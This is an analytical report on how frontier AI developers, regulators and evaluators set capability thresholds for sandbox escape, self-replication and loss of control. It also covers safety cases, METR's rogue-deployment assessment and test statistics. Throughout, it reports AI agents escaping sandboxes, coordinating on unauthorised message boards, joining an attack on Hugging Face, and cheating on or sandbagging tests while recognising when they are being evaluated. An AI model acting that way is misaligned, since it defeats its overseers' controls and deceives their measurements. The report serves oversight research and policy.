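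Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later, the company changed the trigger to a checkpoint, which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically require stronger safeguards. It made the change because it had decided that replication at the levels it first considered "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard", its next set of protections. One of its benchmarks for autonomy was tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 4.9 hours on METR's tasks, which is within that range, though the two sets of tasks differ. The current policy no longer contains the checkpoint.

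Google DeepMind made a similar change. The 2024 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* had a level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves. The September 2025 version has no separate level for this, but describes two levels of "instrumental reasoning", which means working out the intermediate steps toward a goal. A model reaches the lower level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. At the higher level, Google can't rule this out even when it monitors the model's reasoning. Google treats this part of the framework as exploratory. The framework's cyber level concerns how much a model would help attackers cause severe harm. The framework doesn't set a level for escape, but instrumental reasoning is closer to planning than anything in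 Anthropic's thresholds.

The companies had a reasonable argument for demoting their self-replication thresholds, since a model that can copy itself to a rented server can't necessarily cause a catastrophe. But these thresholds came closest to covering the later stages of an escape, and models have improved greatly at those stages since 2024.

### The EU's code of practice

Much of the structure of frontier AI laws comes from AI companies' own frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

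The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must assess for their most advanced models, and defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI's framework uses almost the same words.

The code is more explicit about planning and escape than the company frameworks are. It tells developers to consider abilities including long-horizon planning, evading human oversight and self-replication. Its security section gives sandboxes around models as an example of protection against a model that tries to exfiltrate itself. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, which must include at least one that its model has not yet reached, and adds a safety margin. The code does not set the level at which any of these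 abilities becomes unacceptable.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use, but sets no capability level itself. They must also explain how they manage the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, but only if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the state trusts companies to design their own practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies the power to check them.

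SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An escape that hurts nobody and involves no such deception could fall outside both categories. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face attack showed the need for better rules on sharing information. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes the same approach but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours.

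### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. This commitment accompanied Anthropic's capability thresholds until February 2026.

On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) replaced this with version 3.0. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. It now commits to delaying development or deployment in two situations:

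- **A clear lead.** Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow.
- **Careful competitors.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then match or exceed their standard.

Both commitments are hard to trigger. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. A model also counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. A moderately capable model would be far below this level, so neither commitment would apply to it, even if it could escape.

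Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this gives outsiders no commitment to hold it to. The July 2026 version of the policy was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

### OpenAI's new requirements

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the decision to the attack on Hugging Face and to signs that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the company had also paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, and had added stricter sandboxing, network isolation and continuous security testing.

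Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI made a new monitoring system compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system examines a model's internal activity at every token, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to computing costs. The model that led the July attack had run without such monitoring because OpenAI underestimated what it could do.

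Because this rule defines its threshold by comparison with an existing model, a developer can apply it without first deciding which ability makes a model dangerous. But the August rule did not require this monitoring for models below the threshold, even those able to escape from a badly configured sandbox.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra is the company's first model at the Critical cyber level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This ability would help with an escape, but the threshold is far above what a model needs to escape a sandbox with an ordinary configuration mistake.

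After another escape in September, OpenAI moved away from relying on thresholds alone. In October, Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for three stages (research, use by staff and release to outsiders) and requires OpenAI to review a model before it moves from one stage to the next. During research, monitoring automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These controls would do more than a capability tier to contain a model that OpenAI had underestimated.

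### Safety cases

The November paper also includes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. Engineers already use them in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI had published early guidelines in September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in older industries.

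A threshold allows a developer to carry on until a test finds the dangerous ability, whereas a safety case requires a convincing reason to think the model is safe first, so weak or missing evidence counts against going ahead. For a sandbox, the argument could be that the model can't get out, that it is unlikely to try, or that staff would stop it before it did serious harm. A developer may combine these arguments so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them.

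Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. Its argument about misalignment rests on several claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Sandboxing in training and evaluations is one such safeguard. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models having stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, or relevant abilities changing suddenly as models grow.

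Unlike a general threshold, a safety case can account for a particular model in a particular sandbox. But it is easier to skew in a company's favor, because the company that wants to continue usually writes the argument. Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

### METR's means, motive and opportunity

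METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whole companies rather than single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI internally.

METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into three parts:

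- **Means:** what harmful actions the agents were able to take.
- **Motive:** whether they might attempt such actions.
- **Opportunity:** whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards.

It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

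The July events broadly fit this assessment. OpenAI's agents organised themselves on unauthorised message boards and kept returning to the internet, but they lost their access when the company shut the test down. The fit is imperfect because OpenAI had started the agents itself, as part of a test it knew about, and because the attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, more than "small" might suggest.

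METR's method accounts for differences between companies, which capability thresholds leave out. The same model can be safe in one company and dangerous in another. But the method depends on the companies' cooperation. Any of the four could have silently withdrawn before approving the use of its private information, and each could redact details. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions, partly to preserve its working relationships.

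### A moderately capable model under each approach

Take a model about as capable as Claude Opus 4.5. The last column is an estimate based on the test results in earlier sections:

| Approach | Sandbox escape | Planning | Likely result for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tiers | Not named | One example at the top tier | Tier 1 for loss of control, Tier 1 or 2 for cyber |
| Anthropic's policy | Not named | Not named, though "goal-directed operation" is close | Could cross the misalignment threshold if a company gave it enough access and responsibility |
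| Google DeepMind's levels (2025) | Not named | Implied by "instrumental reasoning" | Unclear, since the result depends on stealth |
| EU code | Sandboxes named as a protection | Named as an ability to consider | The developer decides, using its own tiers |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Not named | Not named | The developer decides, if the law covers it |
| METR's assessment | Part of means and opportunity | Part of means | Depends on the company's safeguards |

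OpenAI's Tier 2 for loss of control requires a model to perform like an expert on long, complex tasks. Opus 4.5 would struggle to qualify, since its 80% time horizon was only 49 minutes. Yet it escaped in every run from containers with the easier weaknesses. A low tier therefore doesn't mean that a model is safe to run in a carelessly configured container. OpenAI designed its tiers to identify models that could cause severe harm, and an escape from one container usually falls far short of that.

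The laws may not cover smaller models at all. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and SB 53 covers models above 10^26. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations as

6 × parameters × training tokens

By this rule, a model with 27 billion parameters would reach the EU's limit after training on about 62 trillion tokens and California's after about 620 trillion. Alibaba reported training Qwen3, an earlier generation of its models, on about 36 trillion. Qwen3.6-27B, the most successful small model in Palisade's replication tests, is therefore probably below both limits. The European Commission can still designate a model below the EU's limit if it considers the risk high enough.

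A safety case would be more useful here than a fixed tier, because a developer would have to describe the sandbox to claim that a model like Opus 4.5 can't escape. The developer would have to show that the container has no known weakness, or that someone would notice an attempt in time. METR's approach would raise the same questions. Its finding about means may also apply to more models now, since Opus 4.6 was at the public frontier during the assessment and has since fallen behind. If so, whether such a model could start a small rogue deployment would depend largely on its inclinations and on how well its operator had secured and monitored its surroundings.

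## Why is it hard to fix a threshold in advance?

Whether a model can escape depends on the sandbox as well as the model, so no single level of ability marks the point where models become dangerous. In SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5 escaped every time from the containers at the two easiest levels, but it never escaped from four of the seven containers at the next level.

A capability threshold describes only the model. To protect people in every sandbox, it would have to be low enough for the most carelessly configured one in use. GPT-5-nano, the weakest model in the first round of that test, sometimes escaped through a simple configuration mistake, so almost every current agent would be over such a threshold. Setting a higher threshold means assuming that operators configure their sandboxes properly.

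The strongest models' success also depends on the target. In Irregular's tests on real products, GPT-6 Astra successfully attacked browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

A developer could solve part of this problem by defining the threshold for a reference sandbox. For example, the threshold might be one escape per 100 runs in a fully patched container with default settings. Evaluators could measure that, and operators with stronger sandboxes would know they had some margin. However, a sandbox can become weaker without anyone changing it, because researchers may publish a new flaw in its software. A model that was below the threshold may then be above it, so evaluators would have to keep repeating the test,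 even for models that had not changed.

### Budgets, tools and checkpoints

A model's score also depends on how evaluators run it. Success in the container tests rose steadily with the token budget, and Marchand and colleagues conclude that budgets, retries and parallel attempts can move a system across capability thresholds. GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of AISI's six longest cyber tasks within 2.5 million tokens, but it solved the task on every attempt when AISI removed the limit.

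A developer can respond by testing with a larger budget than it will allow in practice. That works for agents on its own machines, but users of an open-weight model choose their own budgets. The same money also buys more over time, so a budget that seemed generous when a developer wrote its threshold may soon be ordinary. On the Zero Energy range, the median successful run cost less than half as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra, and Thesis9 puts the fastest run at about $50.

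Evaluators' scoring rules can matter even more than the budget. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | 50% time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours (5–40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13–11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

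If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, whether the model crossed it would have depended on the scoring rule. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. The Decoder reports that AISI also caught five frontier models cheating in 8% to 14% of cyber test runs.

Safety precautions can make tests less realistic. AISI had given its agents internet access so that they would have the tools an attacker would have, but restricted it after agents used it against real people. The restriction was sensible, but testing a model with fewer tools than an attacker would give it may understate what it could do.

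Even a careful test covers only one version of a model. A later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a range that an earlier one had never finished. A developer that tests only before release could miss such a change. It would help to test more checkpoints, improve elicitation, and leave a margin for abilities the tests miss. But nobody knows how large that margin should be, because those abilities haven't been measured.

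### Uneven abilities

Thresholds work best if a model that fails an easy task also fails harder ones. Irregular found no such pattern on FrontierCyber, its test of finding new flaws in real systems:

| Difficulty rating | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Some of this may be noise, but a threshold at "medium" would be a weak predictor of success at "hard".

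A newer model can also score lower than an older one. GPT-5.2 escaped from containers in 27% of runs and GPT-5 in about half, although GPT-5.2 ranks higher on Epoch AI's general index. Claude Opus 4.5 escaped about twice as often as GPT-5.2, despite having a shorter time horizon. A developer would have expected GPT-5.2 to be the most dangerous of the three based on general ability, but might have concluded from the container test that the risk had fallen. GPT-5.2's low score probably reflects its habit of refusing or giving up early as well as its skill.

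Agents are also better at some kinds of work than others. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. A threshold that requires both skill and stealth, as OpenAI's upper loss-of-control tiers do, would miss a model that is skilled enough to escape but not stealthy.

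Developers can reduce this problem by setting several thresholds and acting when a model crosses any of them. But this also causes more false alarms, because each added test may flag a model that poses little danger.

### Tests that soon become too easy

Mythos Preview saturated SandboxEscapeBench within months of its release. METR enlarged its software suite in January 2026 but described the larger version as nearly saturated in its February progress report (METR, 2026). AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which a model then solved in every run. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, who said his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater thought these tests measured only the "most bare bones fundamentals" and were very far from showing whether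 a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

A saturated test can still show whether a model has reached a threshold. If the threshold is solving all 18 container tasks, a model with a perfect score has reached it. Saturation matters more when a developer wants to know how far past the threshold a model is, or how close it is to the next one.

### Agents that work together

Evaluators usually test one agent at a time, but the agents in the July 2026 breakout shared discoveries. A group may cross a threshold that none of its members would reach alone.

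Part of the advantage of several agents over one is a larger total token budget. Samsen Knowledge's *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* summarises an Anthropic test of 1,266 search problems. Set-ups with several agents reached unintended solutions on 0.87% of problems, compared with 0.24% for single agents, and the summary attributes the difference to greater token use. Evaluators could allow for this by giving a single agent the group's whole token budget.

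It is harder to account for what agents leave behind. An agent may find notes or login details from an earlier run, as some did in July, and evaluators who start each run in a clean environment will not see this happen. They could test groups of agents over longer periods, but they would have to guess how many agents to include and what those agents could share.

### What zero successes can show

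Suppose an agent escapes with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the highest p at which such a streak would still happen 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is about 3/n.

| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of missing an escape that happens once in 1,000 runs |
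|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.5% |
| 90 | 3.3% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% |

Five failures are therefore compatible with an agent that escapes almost half the time. (The 43% given earlier for five failures comes from a slightly different formula.) Each model in SandboxEscapeBench was due to make 90 runs. An agent that failed all 90 could still escape about once in 30 runs. An escape with a one in 1,000 chance per run would probably not show up in 90 runs, but would almost certainly happen at least once in 10,000.

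Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access to real systems in six, or about one in 23,500. The agents in those six runs did not have to break through a barrier, but the figures show how rare a serious event can be. A random sample of 90 runs would have had about a 0.4% chance of including one of the six.

Bringing the upper bound down to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs, which can be expensive. Marchand and colleagues estimate that many of their original container runs cost roughly $1 each, so 3,000 would cost about $3,000. A long attempt on an AISI range with Opus 4.6 costs $85, so 3,000 would cost about $255,000. AISI has released a tool called optstop that can reduce the cost by continuing runs where uncertainty is high and stopping them where an estimate is already good enough.

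The bound from extra runs also applies only to one model with one budget in one sandbox, because the formula assumes that every run samples the same conditions. A model tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given weakness, so testing it in a second sandbox is more informative than running it again in the first. If a model failed in 18 sandboxes chosen at random from those in use, it could still be able to escape from up to 15% of the rest. The 18 containers in the benchmark are not a random sample, because the researchers chose them for their weaknesses.

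Evaluators can learn more from failures by recording how far the agent got, as AISI does with the nine milestones on its 32-step range. An agent that reaches the eighth milestone in every run is much more concerning than one that never passes the first, although both have a success rate of zero. SandboxEscapeBench gives no partial credit, so its scores don't show this difference.

### Models that recognise tests

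All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. But models can often tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each record of a past conversation or agent run came from a test. The set had 413 records from tests and 333 from real use.

Each model's score is the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, so this ability is not limited to frontier models. Within each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest.

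Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat these figures as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. They also assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. They did not measure whether a model acts on what it recognises.

Tests of capability are open about their purpose. In SandboxEscapeBench, the model is told that it is playing an escape game, so recognising the test does no harm unless the model then holds back. Tests of propensity depend much more on realism, because a model may behave well when it suspects that someone is watching, or badly when it thinks nothing is real, as Anthropic's models seemed to in their 2026 incidents. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

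### Deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it holds back in a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) studied how well evaluators could detect this. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

After 160 hours, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, which is still worse than chance.

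Training was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. After evaluators trained a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test, it performed at its full level. Some honest models also improved, so a higher score was poor evidence of sandbagging. To set a threshold, though, evaluators mainly need to know the model's full ability, which they can measure without knowing why the first score was low.

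Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance may be harder to restore in a model with its own reasons for holding back than in one whose abilities are locked behind a password. They studied ten models on tests that had clear correct answers, unlike an open-ended escape. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) also discusses the concern that a model could resist the training evaluators use to bring out its ability.

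Today's models may not be very good at gaming tests. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo Research's sandbagging tests, but in about 70% of the samples it was completely wrong about what the test measured. A simpler explanation for GPT-5.2's poor container score is that the model often refused openly. Sandbagging is therefore a smaller problem for current escape tests than low budgets or refusals, but it could grow as models get better at recognising tests.

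### The case for thresholds

Despite these difficulties, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds in the policies of nine developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A company that sets a threshold commits to a decision before it knows how expensive that decision will be. Without a threshold, managers can always argue that the latest model is only slightly more capable than the last.

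The clearest example is OpenAI's response to Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reached this view on 7 August and then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It also applied its strictest isolation rules to work with the model, and much of that work stopped until it could meet those rules. The threshold did not have to be exact to have these effects, because reasonable doubt about whether Astra met it was enough.

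The same case also shows that a threshold can miss a model capable of taking part in an attack. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, as below Critical, so the rule requiring safeguards during development did not apply to it. OpenAI's first pause followed the attack, not a capability test result.

Supporters can answer that OpenAI had set the threshold too high. A developer could require basic precautions for any agent that runs code and save the more demanding ones for more capable models. Patching software and closing unused connections take little effort, so applying them to a model that doesn't need them does little harm. Stricter measures, such as OpenAI's new monitoring with its 20% computing overhead, are harder to apply to every agent.

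A developer can also add a margin for future progress. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it did this by assuming aggressive growth in the time horizon over the next six months, but it could not rule out a break in the trend. Such a break has happened for tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning. One group of researchers predicted that these tasks could exceed 7 minutes of human work by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes in 2026.

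Developers can revise thresholds when forecasts fail, as OpenAI is now doing. But revisions can also weaken thresholds, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both dropped their separate thresholds for self-replication. For open-weight models, revision may come too late because, as AISI points out, once developers release the weights, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the model.

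### Assuming that the agent can escape

An operator could instead assume that any agent may be able to escape and ask whether the safeguards would still prevent serious harm. Marchand and colleagues similarly advise developers to treat plain container isolation as insufficient by default. After the July attack, OpenAI designed its network controls so that an agent that breaks through one barrier still can't reach the internet or another internal network.

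Cost is one argument for this approach. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a safeguard adds $1 to each run and an escape would do $1 million of damage. The safeguard is worth buying if it prevents more than one escape per million runs. To show that an agent escapes less often than that without the safeguard, evaluators would need about three million runs without an escape. The level of risk that justifies a cheap safeguard can therefore be far too low to measure, so the operator may as well buy it without waiting for a test.

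This argument doesn't show how strong the safeguards must be. An attacker with unlimited ability could defeat any sandbox, so the operator has to estimate the limit of the attacker's capability. Evidence for a safeguard also has the same statistical weakness as evidence about a model. If testers fail in all 90 attempts to break a sandbox, the true success rate could still be about 3%.

Operators of moderately capable models can test their sandbox with a much stronger model. If the stronger model fails with a large budget and good elicitation, the weaker one will probably fail too. The inference is imperfect, because the weaker model may be better at some tasks, but operators don't have to work out exactly how capable it is. Developers at the frontier can't run this test because they have no stronger model.

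An argument from safeguards can also take into account what a model is inclined to do. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at cyberattacks but far less likely to bypass restrictions, according to SecurityWeek. Under a capability threshold, Astra would count as more dangerous whatever its inclinations. A safety case could include Astra's better behaviour as evidence of safety, though evaluation awareness makes such evidence less reliable.

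### The case for repeated assessment

METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company a much more promising way to assess misalignment risk than the usual assessment of one model at release. It designed its first Frontier Risk Report to be repeatable for this reason, and tentatively planned another for late 2026. Repeated assessments can catch new checkpoints, newly published flaws and changes to the sandbox, which people setting a threshold years earlier could not anticipate.

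The interval between assessments matters because models can improve substantially before the next one. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 1.6 in three months, 2.4 in six months and 5.9 in a year. METR's first assessment covered the period up to 16 March 2026. By 26 May, about ten weeks later, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet from their sandboxes during training, well before the July breakout. METR had expected the risk to grow within months, but expecting this could not close the route the agents used.

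A developer could combine a threshold with repeated assessment by setting a low threshold that triggers a full review of the model and its sandbox, then repeating the review on a schedule and after any major change. Setting this threshold would be easier than identifying the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous, because it only has to mark when closer review is due.

### What better tests could improve

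Larger budgets and better agent software would reduce elicitation gaps. Evaluators could also train models briefly on the task before testing them, which would bring out ability hidden by refusals or sandbagging. More runs would narrow the statistical bounds, partial credit would reveal near misses, and tests with groups of agents would show how much cooperation adds. Harder ranges would delay saturation, although if a range takes five months to build, models may saturate it in less time.

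Even with better tests, the results would still depend on the sandbox. Evaluators can test a model in more kinds of sandbox, but they cannot cover every configuration that operators will create or flaws that nobody has yet discovered. Tests would also still miss the rarest escapes, because a developer may run agents far more often in ordinary work than any evaluator can in a test. Evaluation awareness may become a bigger problem, because newer models recognise tests more reliably. More realistic tests could slow that trend, but a realistic escape test gives the agent more access to real systems, which is the risk that led AISI to restrict its own tests.
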